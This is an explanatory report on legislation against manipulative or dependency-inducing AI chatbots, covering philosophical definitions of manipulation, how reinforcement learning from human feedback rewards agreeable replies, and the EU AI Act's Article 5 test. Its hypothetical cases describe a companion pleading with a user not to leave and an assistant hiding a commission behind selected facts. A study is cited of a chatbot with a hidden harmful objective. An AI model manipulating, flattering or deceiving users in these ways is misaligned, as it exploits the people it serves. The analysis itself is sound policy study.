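# Banning AI systems that manipulate users or make them dependent: definitions, legal tests and the role of consent

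## The systems concerned and the laws that restrict them

A growing number of laws restrict AI systems that manipulate their users, make them emotionally dependent or damage their mental health. Manipulation is influence that exploits or bypasses a person's judgment, whereas persuasion gives the person reasons or evidence to examine and reject. A person is emotionally dependent on an AI system when their reliance on it for comfort, closeness or approval is hard for them to control and displaces other parts of their life. The European Union adopted a ban on certain manipulative AI practices in 2024. China, Australia and several US states followed with their own rules, and much of the newer legislation concerns children. Lawmakers mainly have chatbots in mind, which are programs that hold conversations in ordinary language.

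### Companions and general-purpose assistants

Current chatbots run on large language models, which are statistical models that developers train on huge quantities of text to continue any passage with plausible words. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, define AI companions as chatbots of this kind "designed for personalised, emotionally engaging interactions". Their examples are Character.AI and Replika, whose users can customise a companion and often become strongly attached to it. A report by the French law clinic SciencesPo DIGILAW Clinique and the European consumers' organisation BEUC lists the features that distinguish companions from other chatbots: memory of earlier conversations, replies that mirror the user's emotions, a human-like design, and availability at any hour.

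A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, is a chatbot that its provider (the company that makes the system available) offers for many tasks, including drafting letters, writing code and explaining homework. It differs from a companion chatbot mostly in what the provider offers it for and how a person uses it, and the underlying model may be the same. A student can ask an assistant about chemistry in the afternoon and then use it as a companion at night by telling it about a break-up.

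Olunrewaju's *How countries are regulating AI companion chatbots to protect children* distinguishes three kinds of chatbot: those built into social and messaging platforms, standalone general-purpose chatbots, and standalone platforms made for social interaction. Snapchat's My AI is an example of the first kind. The paper describes companionship and emotional support as common uses of all three. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that general-purpose assistants share the properties behind compulsive use and emotional dependency, such as flattery, with apps sold as girlfriends.

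Legislators therefore have to choose whether a law applies to products based on their stated purpose or on what they can do. China's rules exempt services that people use as work assistants or in education and research, according to Duball, in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. The European Commission's proposed KIDS Act, a child-protection regulation, places the same duties on AI companions and on "general conversational chatbots" that minors can reach. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, notes that the distinction between these two categories therefore has little legal significance. A law based on stated purpose can miss the assistant that a lonely person confides in every night, but one based on capabilities will catch nearly every chatbot on the market.

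### Training, memory and revenue

Developers build a chatbot in stages. They begin by training a language model to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. The resulting model writes fluently but does not reliably answer questions, so the developer trains it further on examples of good replies. Human ratings come in after that, in a procedure with the technical name of reinforcement learning from human feedback:

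1. The model produces two or more replies to the same message, and a person marks which one is better.
2. From many such comparisons the developer trains a second model, the reward model, which gives any reply a numerical score. In the usual formulation, the probability that a rater prefers one reply to another depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores mean a probability of 50%, a gap of one point about 73%, and a gap of two points about 88%.
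3. The developer adjusts the chatbot in many small steps so that its replies earn higher scores, usually with a penalty that stops it from drifting too far from its starting point.

Developers also use ratings from other AI models and tasks with checkable answers, but human preferences remain important in shaping how a chatbot talks to people. The scores reflect what raters liked when they read a reply, which is not always what serves the user a month later. If a user describes a quarrel with a friend, for example, raters may prefer a warm reply that takes the user's side to one suggesting that the friend had a point. If they choose that way often enough, training makes the chatbot more agreeable with everybody. Training can thus produce consistently empathic and agreeable replies, which, as Roeingh observes, can make a chatbot feel like a friend even if it doesn't call itself one.

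A language model on its own retains nothing between conversations and works only from the text the software gives it. To give a chatbot memory, the provider stores facts or summaries from earlier conversations and inserts the relevant ones alongside the user's next message. Providers personalise chatbots in much the same way, by inserting the user's preferences, chosen character or favoured tone.

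A companion that brings up yesterday's argument or a recurring fear can seem, in Roeingh's account, like someone who knows the user, while a chatbot without memory would offer only separate sessions. Memory can also protect users. If a child mentioned suicidal thoughts last night, a system with no record of it could miss vital context today. The KIDS Act proposal would by default bar providers from reusing information from a minor's earlier conversations, but it tries to preserve this protective use by allowing reuse where safety requires it.

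Providers earn money from chatbots mainly through subscriptions, paid extras and advertising, which create different incentives. Every reply uses computing power, so a subscriber on a flat monthly fee costs the provider more with each message, and the provider mainly wants that subscriber to renew. With advertising, the provider benefits from longer conversations because they leave more room for adverts. Free users are also valuable because some will later pay and their conversations can supply training data, although China's measures forbid providers to train on sensitive personal data from companion conversations. Under any of these arrangements, the provider loses when a user leaves for good, and an attached user is less likely to leave.

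That incentive does not prove that any particular company set out to make people dependent, but it helps to explain features that bring users back, such as rewards and push notifications. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a paper from a US technology think tank, describes a federal bill, the CHATBOT Act, that would let parents switch both off.

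### How many people use chatbots for emotional support

By February 2026, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to the international safety report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). This figure covers use for any purpose, so it does not show how many of these people use the systems emotionally.

In 2025 Vian Bakir and a colleague screened 1,279 UK teenagers for a survey of AI companion users and found 270 who were not users. Around 79% of the sample had therefore used an AI companion, as the colleague reports in Tech Policy Press. This percentage shows how far the products have spread, but it does not distinguish teenagers who tried one once from those who talk to one every evening. The survey also led the two researchers to think that the typical AI companion is a confidant rather than a lover.

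According to SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC, a survey published in November 2025 by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, found that 42% of teenagers reported an AI companion as a friend, 42% reported turning to one for mental health support, and 43% for advice on romantic relationships. Nearly one in five said that they, or someone they knew, had been in a romantic relationship with an AI system. The share who had been in one themselves must be lower, and it is unclear from the account whether the other percentages also count acquaintances. Emotional use among teenagers is evidently common, but neither survey establishes how many of them are dependent.

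### The main instruments and their status

Older laws already apply to some of these products. Negreiro and Anaç note that the EU has no legal framework specific to AI companions, though the AI Act, the Digital Services Act (on online platforms) and the General Data Protection Regulation may apply to them. In May 2025 the Italian data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million, partly because it had no proper legal basis for processing users' data and did too little to verify their ages.

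Newer laws target the conduct itself. In the United States, most of the activity is at the state level. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills across 37 states for the year. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that twelve states had passed some form of chatbot safety law by July. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes the California law of that name, which requires operators either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors.

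Congress has not agreed on a text. The House of Representatives passed a package of children's online safety bills, but its future is unclear because the Senate has differing versions of some of the measures, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee later advanced four bills of its own on addictive design and chatbots, and that several senators called the House package "toothless". Another Senate bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, responds to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). Any of these bills not enacted by 3 January 2027, when the present Congress ends, will lapse.

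Australia's lower house extended the Digital Duty of Care bill to chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage children to depend on them in place of human relationships (Telecompaper, *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*). *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) reports that the bill has since passed. The EU's Digital Fairness Act, a broad revision of consumer law, is at a much earlier stage. The Commission has published it, but the European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

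| Place | Instrument | Date | Status | Text or report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, Article 5 | 2 February 2025 | In force | Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 |
| European Union | KIDS Act | 17 September 2026 | Proposed | Roeingh |
| European Union | Digital Fairness Act | 11 November 2026 | Proposed | EU Internet Law & Policy Blog |
| China | Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services | 15 July 2026 | In force | Duball |
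| New York | S9051B | 28 October 2026 | Signed; in force from 1 January 2027 | LaCasse |
| California | SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | 10 September 2026 | Signed | Eichen and Leong |
| Australia | Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026 | November 2026 | Passed by Parliament | So |
| United States (federal) | House children's online safety package | 29 June 2026 | Passed by the House only | PYMNTS |
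| United States (federal) | Four Senate bills on addictive design and chatbots | August 2026 | Proposed; through committee | Law360 |

### Bans, duties and disclosure rules

Some of these instruments are bans, which forbid a practice or a feature. New York's law, for example, prohibits a dozen "unsafe" features when a companion chatbot interacts with someone under 18. A provider that breaks a ban cannot defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care or warned the user, unless the ban allows that defence. Some bans apply only under further conditions. The EU's Article 5 requires significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it.

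A duty requires the provider to do something, such as assess risks, test the product or watch for users in distress. Australia's law takes this form, as does the part of China's measures on detecting emotional distress. Compliance depends on the provider's precautions, so a provider can breach a duty before anyone is harmed, and a user can be harmed even if the provider has complied fully.

A disclosure rule requires the provider to tell users something but does not otherwise restrict the product. The AI Act's rule that chatbot providers must disclose that their systems are not human starts on 2 August 2026, according to Duball.

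One statute can combine all of these. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, whom LaCasse interviewed, says California's law bars emotionally manipulative behaviour but also requires safety assessments, independent audits and parental controls, whereas New York's relies on categories of forbidden behaviour. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that Gluck sees laws generally moving from disclosure and crisis protocols towards rules on design. But Gluck finds several of New York's categories broad or undefined, and asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

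Ambrose wants legislators to focus on transparency, targeted safeguards and parental controls, arguing that blanket bans and universal age checks cut children off from useful tools and burden adults. But a disclosure notice can do little beyond correcting a false belief. Many people who grow attached to an AI companion already know that it is software, and telling them again does not change the attachment. A ban does not have this weakness, but it needs a definition that providers can apply before they release a product and that courts can apply afterwards.

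The laws in the table therefore raise three questions. The first is which kinds of influence they forbid, since a good teacher, an advertisement and a flattering chatbot all change what people do. The second is which kinds of dependence they forbid, since a person may return to a chatbot every day because it helps. The third is whether consent can make an otherwise prohibited companion permissible when the user is an adult who understands how it works and wants it anyway.

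## Persuasion and manipulation: the competing definitions

A law against manipulation has to allow ordinary persuasion, but philosophers disagree about how to distinguish the two. They agree on the clearest cases. A doctor who shows a patient the results of a drug trial is persuading her, whereas Shakespeare's Iago is manipulating Othello when he plants a handkerchief to make him suspect his wife. Nagging, flattery, guilt trips and a good deal of advertising fall between these cases, as does much of what worries lawmakers about chatbots.

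### Persuasion, coercion, deception and nudging

In the Google DeepMind paper *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues describe rational persuasion as relying on reasons and being open about its goals. Like many writers, they also use "persuasion" more broadly, for any attempt to change a belief or behaviour, which makes manipulation a form of persuasion. EU guidance on the AI Act has its own category of "lawful persuasion", so the word's meaning depends on the source.

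Coercion leaves a person's reasoning intact but removes their acceptable alternatives. If a manager threatens to sack anyone who refuses to work late, the staff understand their position and stay because they have no real choice. If the manager offers overtime pay instead, they can turn it down, so the offer is persuasion.

Deceiving someone means deliberately causing them to believe something false. Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, which can also work without falsehood. For example, someone who knows that their partner still feels guilty about last week can truthfully mention it during an unrelated argument to wear the partner down.

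Nudging is harder to classify. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein define it as arranging choices in a way that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding an option or significantly altering financial incentives. A cafeteria manager who puts the fruit at eye level is nudging. So is a surgeon who mentions a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate, because some evidence suggests that patients then choose the operation more often, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). The definition covers options and financial incentives but not how the influence works on the mind, so a nudge may or may not also be manipulative.

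Some defenders of nudges argue that the surgeon has to present the number one way or the other, so choosing the more effective way cannot be manipulation. In the encyclopedia's counterexample, a passenger on a crowded subway car is on his way to a job interview. He is bound to bump into people, but that does not entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, a provider must choose some way for a companion chatbot to respond to a goodbye, but that does not entitle it to choose the response that works best on lonely people.

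### Three test cases

Case A involves a companion app. The user, who knows it is software, types that she is going to bed. The companion replies that it will be lonely without her and begs her to stay a few more minutes. The app's provider chose this kind of reply because it makes sessions longer.

Case B adapts an example from *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by the legal scholar Tegan Cohen. A man who wants to quit smoking asks a coaching app to frighten him and make him feel guilty whenever he is about to smoke. When he reports a craving, the app sends him a photograph of a diseased lung and a message asking what he will tell his daughter. All the information it gives him about smoking is true.

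In case C, a shopper asks a general-purpose assistant which dishwasher to buy. The provider earns a commission on one model and has instructed the assistant to favour it. The answer contains only true statements but omits that this model breaks down more often than its rivals. The shopper buys the model without knowing about the commission.

### Getting past a person's reasoning

One simple definition is that manipulation bypasses reason, meaning that it produces behaviour without any input from the person's deliberation. This fits subliminal advertising as people commonly imagine it, where a "Drink Coke" message flashes past too quickly to notice and makes the audience buy Coke. Such messages almost certainly don't work that well, but if they did, they would clearly be manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that hardly anything else fits the definition. Guilt trips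 and sulks don't, because people notice them and think about how to respond.

Defenders can broaden the definition to cover any non-rational influence, but then it includes too much. Graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking would count as manipulative even if they were fair, and so would dressing smartly for an interview or asking someone to imagine how their victim feels. If defenders reply that some emotional appeals are rational, they still have to explain which ones, and the definition was supposed to settle that.

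The philosopher Massimo Renzo argues that a manipulator uses a person's reasoning instead of bypassing it, while intentionally interfering with their efforts to respond to the reasons they have. The person ends up doing something they have no good reason to do, or doing the right thing for the wrong reason. This describes Othello well, since he reasons his way to disaster. But the definition leaves open which reasons matter. The user in case A has a reason to sleep, but she may also have a reason to stay with something that comforts her.

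*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) instead defines manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition works best for targeted advertising. Suppose a platform infers that a teenager is feeling low and picks that moment to show her an advert for a beauty product. She sees the advert but doesn't know why it appeared then, so she can't take the reason into account. The definition also clearly separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open.

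But some apparent manipulation is also open. In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill in which Janice plans a trip to New York and her father keeps telling her that he and her mother will be "sick with fear" if she goes. She feels so guilty that she cancels, although his tactic is obvious. In another case Klenk borrows, an employee competing for a promotion drinks in front of a rival who is a recovering alcoholic, and doesn't hide the aim. The rival relapses and loses the promotion.

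Defenders of the hidden-influence account deny that these are cases of manipulation. They argue that a person who knows that someone is playing on their guilt can weigh that knowledge like any other consideration. If they cannot resist, it is coercion, and if they can resist but give in, they have acted on a bad reason. This position is consistent, but it describes Janice's case poorly. She could have boarded the plane, so "coercion" is the wrong word, and calling her father's behaviour persuasion by bad reasons puts it in the same class as a weak argument, when most people would think he had done something worse.

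Klenk also objects that if influence must stay hidden to be manipulation, a car salesman who plays on a customer's pride stops manipulating as soon as the customer sees through him, even though his words and intentions are the same. The definition would then encourage governments to train the public to spot tricks when they should be restraining the people who use them. Defenders of the definition can answer this objection more easily than the previous one, by defining a manipulative practice as a strategy that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation, even if it fails on a particular target. Courts already apply similar standards to careless or misleading conduct.

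It also matters whether the content of a message must be hidden or only the intent behind it, a distinction Tegan Cohen takes from the philosopher Radim Bělohrad. If someone flashes images of cancerous lungs for a millisecond during a film, the audience perceives neither. On a cigarette packet's warning label, both are obvious. When a tobacco company pays influencers to put cigarettes in their posts, teenagers see the cigarettes but not the attempt to sell them, and for Bělohrad this concealed intent is enough for manipulation. In all three test cases the content is on the screen, so only the intent could be hidden.

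### Trickery and pressure

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, instead defines manipulation by the state the influence is meant to leave a person in. In his view, beliefs, desires, emotions and attention all have ideals. For example, a belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should rest on whatever matters most to the choice at hand. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to make another person fall short of these ideals. Deception is therefore only one form of manipulation, and the account explains everything Iago does to Othello, including instilling the false belief, the groundless suspicion and the rage.

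In Noggle's account, these ideals are the influencer's own. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, regards it as the most significant account of this type. Oddly, it implies that a quack who frightens patients about a harmless food isn't manipulating them if he fears the food himself. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard, under which the fear is faulty because the food is safe. A legislator would have to choose between the two standards, because under Noggle's a provider could escape liability if it sincerely believed its own exaggerations.

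The trickery account is weakest on cases of pressure. A teenager who nags for a new phone may give the parent no false beliefs, and the parent's irritation may be reasonable. To cover such cases, other writers define manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in a 1986 book on informed consent, describe a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course, but takes it for the sake of their relationship. The patient could have refused, though it would have been awkward.

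Pressure cannot be all there is to manipulation either, since Iago manipulates Othello without it. Most defenders of the pressure account claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate. The philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that manipulation works by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. The definition of manipulation as influence that exploits or bypasses judgment also combines two alternatives. Philosophers find such definitions unsatisfying because they don't explain what the alternatives have in common. This is a minor defect in a statute, since legislators often list alternatives.

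Noggle has since tried to supply the common element. His Mistake Account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing mistakes. A false belief is one kind of mistake, and acting against one's own better judgment is another. The account uses the second kind to explain pressure: the parent thinks that the child shouldn't have the phone but gives in anyway. However, people who yield to pressure don't always act against their better judgment, as the account claims they do. A parent might calmly decide that a quiet weekend is worth the price of a phone, and the teenager would still have got it by nagging.

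Shlomo Cohen, another philosopher, doubts that any list of necessary and sufficient conditions can define manipulation. He thinks people call an influence manipulative to the degree that it resembles the standard examples, in features such as exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, lacking transparency and having unwanted effects on the person. If he is right, manipulation has no sharp boundary, and a legislator who needs one will have to choose where to draw it. De Marco and Davies, in *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, announce that comments from four more authors on the exchange between Noggle and Shlomo Cohen are planned for March 2027.

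### Respect and carelessness

In a definition that Klenk quotes from Sunstein's earlier work, an action is manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Sunstein's *Manipulation* (2025) recounts how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica treated people who used a personality app as having agreed to let it track their behaviour online. This fits the earlier definition because the users gave permission unwittingly, without considering whether to allow the tracking.

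Sunstein does not require the influence to be hidden, so his definition can cover an open guilt trip. He omits this requirement partly because he finds it too difficult to specify what would have to be disclosed. A government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets, for example, might also have to explain the psychology that makes them effective. His definition instead depends heavily on the word "sufficiently". Tegan Cohen objects that this word leaves too much room for subjective judgment, when a regulator needs to identify what makes an influence unacceptable.

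In another objection, the police rightly trick a kidnapper into releasing a hostage. If "sufficient" means as much engagement as one owes the person, the police have engaged his deliberation sufficiently and so have not manipulated him, but they obviously have. Sunstein answers demands for precision by saying that an approximate definition is enough for a legal right against certain forms of manipulation. Courts do apply words like "reasonable", but they take years of decisions to settle what such words mean, and a company testing a chatbot before release would have little guidance in the meantime.

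Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. An influencer acts manipulatively if they try to get someone to do, think or feel something without regard to whether their method reveals to that person any reasons there may be for doing so. The influencer needn't be hostile or secretive. Klenk's best example is the push notification. Reminders from the meditation app Headspace are not manipulative if its designers chose them because they help users see why they might want to meditate, but they are if the designers would have sent them anyway to increase use of the app.

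Many ordinary acts are manipulative under this definition. Most sellers care little whether their methods reveal a buyer's reasons, as do parents trying to get a toddler to wear a coat. Klenk accepts this and replies that "manipulative" should be a neutral description that leaves open whether an act is wrong. A legislator who adopted the definition could hardly ban everything it covers and would need to add a condition, such as harm.

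Other philosophers also separate the two questions, though most think there is at least a presumption against manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into keeping to her decision may be doing the right thing, but it would have been better to find another way. Shlomo Cohen goes further, arguing that manipulation isn't typically bad because people use it constantly to put each other at ease. Akbulut and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that manipulation always causes what they call process harm by failing to respect a person's ability to deliberate. It may or may not also cause outcome harm, by leading the person to act against their own interests.

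### The accounts applied to the cases

The table applies each definition to the cases as described above.

| Account | A: companion pleads at goodbye | B: coach uses fear and guilt on request | C: assistant gives selected true facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason entirely | No | No | No |
| Any non-rational influence | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Only if the user doesn't realise why it pleads | No | Yes |
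| Trickery (Noggle) | Yes | No, if the fear and guilt suit the facts | Yes |
| Pressure short of coercion | Yes | Yes | No |
| Too little appeal to deliberation (Sunstein) | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Carelessness about reasons (Klenk) | Yes | Depends on why the provider chose the method | Usually yes |

The hidden-influence account differs from nearly all the others on Case A. Its defenders considered a similar case, in which Uber messaged drivers who tried to log off, asking whether they were sure and telling them that demand was high. They concluded that these messages were not manipulative, because they were neither hidden nor closely targeted. They would have worried if Uber had timed the messages to drivers' unpaid bills without the drivers knowing. By the same reasoning, a stock plea from a companion would be acceptable if the user understood that it was there to keep her online.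 It would become manipulative if the software used what she had said about her loneliness to time the plea without her realising.

On the trickery account, case A is manipulation because the user's guilt is misplaced. This assumes the ordinary view that the companion has no feelings to hurt, and that the provider shares this view. On the pressure account, case A is manipulation whether or not the companion has feelings, because the plea makes leaving uncomfortable.

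The answer in case B depends on whether one looks at the single message or the whole arrangement. The message about the man's daughter, taken alone, applies emotional pressure at a weak moment, as the plea in case A does. But he asked for such messages, and Tegan Cohen classes apps of this kind as persuasion because the user knows about the influence and it serves his own goals. Noggle's accounts also suggest that the coach is not manipulating him, since fear of lung disease is an appropriate response to smoking and the coach is helping him follow his better judgment. That verdict would change if the coach told him that one more cigarette would kill him. Sunstein's definition gives no clear answer, because the man deliberated when he set up the coach but may not be deliberating when the photograph arrives. Whether his request makes the method permissible is a separate question about consent,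 since an influence can be both manipulative and permissible.

In Case C, the truth of each statement does little to settle whether the assistant manipulates the shopper. The shopper reasons from accurate facts to the false conclusion that the dishwasher is the best buy, and the assistant selected those facts because of a hidden commission. This makes it manipulation under both the trickery and the hidden-influence accounts. Sunstein generally regards giving people information as an appeal to their deliberation, which would favour the assistant, but here the shopper deliberates without the most important fact.

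Klenk's definition has a gap because it concerns only reasons for doing what the influencer wants. A provider that would use any method that sold dishwashers is careless in Klenk's sense, but one that insisted on giving genuine reasons to buy and left out the reasons against does not seem to be.

Many people would probably want to restrict A and C but not B. The trickery account comes closest to that result, but it requires someone to judge which emotions are appropriate and which facts are most relevant. Every useful answer leaves something out, so a court would need a standard for omissions that a short, honest recommendation could meet.

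### What an outside observer could check

Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes people don't need an agreed definition. They can identify the feature of an influence that prompted the complaint and ask whether that feature is a problem. This suits the law, because whoever brings a case has to prove particular facts. Together, the accounts identify four such features: falsity, covertness, exploitation of a weakness, and indifference to whether the influence gives people true beliefs or good reasons.

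False statements are the easiest to check, because an investigator can compare what a chatbot said with the record. Omissions take more work. In case C, the investigator could ask the assistant the same question many times, with and without the instruction to favour one model, and see whether the instruction makes it leave out the breakdown rate. Misplaced emotions are much harder to check, because no record shows how guilty a person ought to feel about saying goodnight to a chatbot.

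To assess covertness, an investigator can establish what the provider told its users and what instructions it gave the system. A commission set out in a contract but never shown to users on screen is good evidence of a hidden purpose. It is harder to discover what a particular user realised, so a legal test would work better if it were based on what an ordinary user would have understood.

Experiments can also show how much an influence depends on people not recognising it. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that displayed the chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than the beliefs of people who saw no such disclosures. The disclosures combined the objective with criticism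 of the tactics, so the result doesn't separate the effect of learning the chatbot's purpose from the effect of a general warning. Beliefs also still shifted somewhat despite the disclosures, which is a reason to doubt that disclosure makes an influence harmless.

Transcripts and logs can show that a system exploited a weakness. Readers can learn to recognise appeals to guilt or fear in a transcript, and Akbulut and colleagues use the number of such manipulative cues as a proxy for process harm. But case A and case B both use guilt, so to tell them apart an observer also needs to know what the user asked for and whether the influence worked for or against it. Logs can reveal targeting, for instance if an AI companion pleads more often with users who have described themselves as lonely.

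Indifference is the hardest of the four to observe, because it lies in the provider's reasons for choosing a method. An investigator cannot identify it from a transcript, since a careless provider and a conscientious one might send the same message. But companies leave records of such choices. If the provider in case A tested several farewells and kept the one that produced the longest sessions, without asking whether users were glad they had stayed, its test results would be strong evidence of indifference. A legal test based on this criterion would work only if the regulator could demand those records.

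## The European Union's test for prohibited manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act turns several of these features into a legal test. It prohibits a practice only if all of the following are true:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques materially distort the behaviour of a person or group, or have that as their objective. Material distortion means appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
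4. As a result, people take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
5. That decision causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique, through the changed behaviour, to the harm.

The Act leaves most of these terms undefined, but the European Commission explains them in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission approved the text as a draft on 4 February 2025, two days after the ban took effect. Formal adoption had to wait until every language version was ready, according to the Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025). *Prohibited practices*, an overview by the German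 regulator Bundesnetzagentur, reports that all the versions have been available since 29 July 2025 and gives the same conditions for Article 5(1)(a) as the February text.

The Commission's original 2021 proposal covered only subliminal techniques. The European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Both additions were in the draft by spring 2023, along with the requirement of significant harm, according to a table in the law firm Taylor Wessing's summary, *AI Act* (2023). The harm had to be "likely" in that draft and "reasonably likely" in the final text. The additions matter a great deal for chatbots. Under the original wording, a regulator could hardly have objected to the pleading companion in case A or the dishwasher recommendation in case C, because users can read every word of both.

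### Systems on the market and in use

A provider places a system on the market when it first makes it available in the EU, free or for payment, whether through the cloud, as a download or inside a physical product. "Use" covers the rest of the system's life, including misuse that nobody could have foreseen. The ban covers both providers and deployers. It also applies to companies outside the EU if they offer their systems in the EU or people there use the output. Open-source systems are not exempt.

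The Act exempts research and development before a system is released, so developers may experiment with manipulative techniques during that period. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, so the provider in case A could not use it to test different farewells on its customers.

Article 5 applies to every AI system, whatever its stated purpose, so it covers a general assistant that someone confides in as well as an app sold as a companion. The European Commission gives a general-purpose chatbot as one example. The Commission expects the provider to build in safeguards against foreseeable manipulation before release and to exclude prohibited uses in contracts with deployers.

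### The technique

Subliminal techniques influence people without their awareness. The European Commission lists familiar examples, such as images flashed too quickly to notice and speech masked by other sounds. It also lists misdirection, which draws attention to one thing so that the person misses another, and altering people's sense of time in a way that makes them impatient or dependent. These last two examples go somewhat beyond the ordinary meaning of "subliminal", and a court might not accept them.

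Purposefully manipulative techniques are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. They typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances that make a person easier to influence. The Commission's examples are background sounds that make users anxious and messages tailored to an individual's personal data. Despite the word "purposefully", the provider need not have intended the manipulation.

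This description is close to the definition of manipulation as influence that exploits or bypasses judgment. It does not require the influence to be hidden. Recital 29, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, extends the ban to influence that people notice but cannot control or resist. But the Commission describes manipulation as covert "in most cases", so secrecy is still useful evidence.

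Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information that deceives people, or is meant to, and influences what they do. One of the Commission's examples is a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to run a scam. The Commission would not usually treat a language model's occasional invention of facts as a deceptive technique if the company has warned users, added safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive fields such as health and elections. Telling users that they are talking to a machine also reduces the risk of deception, but the Commission accepts that some techniques may still distort their behaviour.

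### Distorted behaviour and a different decision

The European Commission interprets "appreciably impairing" as substantially reducing someone's ability to make an informed and autonomous decision. To make an informed decision, a person needs to know the available options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system may be affecting their behaviour. Few people could explain how any recommendation system affects them, so regulators who took the last requirement literally would have to treat most online choices as uninformed. The scope of the prohibition therefore depends heavily on how much impairment regulators consider appreciable.

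An authority can act before behaviour has changed if the technique is capable of changing it. The authority judges this from the circumstances, the scientific evidence and what is known about the system's influence in real life. The Commission takes this approach from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law on how businesses treat consumers.

The Commission's guidelines take the "average consumer" from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, meaning someone reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. For the AI Act, the relevant person is the average member of the group that the system affects. In *Compass Banca*, a case from Italy, the Court of Justice held in November 2024 that cognitive biases may impair even an average consumer's decisions. An average is of little help when a chatbot adapts its approach to each user, so the Commission allows authorities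 to examine the effect on specific individuals where manipulation is highly personalised.

The decision can be about anything, including whether to follow advice. The Commission imagines a well-being chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes some of them to exercise excessively without rest or water. If the provider could reasonably expect certain users to follow this advice and suffer a heart attack, and took no suitable precautions, the chatbot falls under the ban even though the provider wanted people to be healthy. The example also shows that a system can break the rule because of its effect on some users, even if most come to no harm.

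### What makes harm significant

The harm may be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Since the Act does not define "significant", the European Commission draws a set of factors from other EU laws:

- **Severity:** how serious the objective and observable effects are.
- **Context and cumulative effects:** the existing situation, and what repeated actions add up to.
- **Scale and intensity:** how strong the effects are and how many people suffer them.
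- **Vulnerability:** a harm that is minor for most people may be significant for a child, an older person or someone with a disability.
- **Duration and reversibility:** lasting or irreversible harm typically qualifies, while brief and reversible harm may not unless it happens often.

Deaths, injuries and serious effects on health meet the threshold for significant harm, but bruises and temporary discomfort generally do not. The Commission adds that the effects on individuals must be material and significant in every case, which is hard to reconcile with counting the number of people affected. If a million shoppers each lose €50, they lose €50 million in total, but none of them has suffered much. On the most natural reading, the number of people affected can make a significant harm worse, but many trivial losses do not add up to a significant harm.

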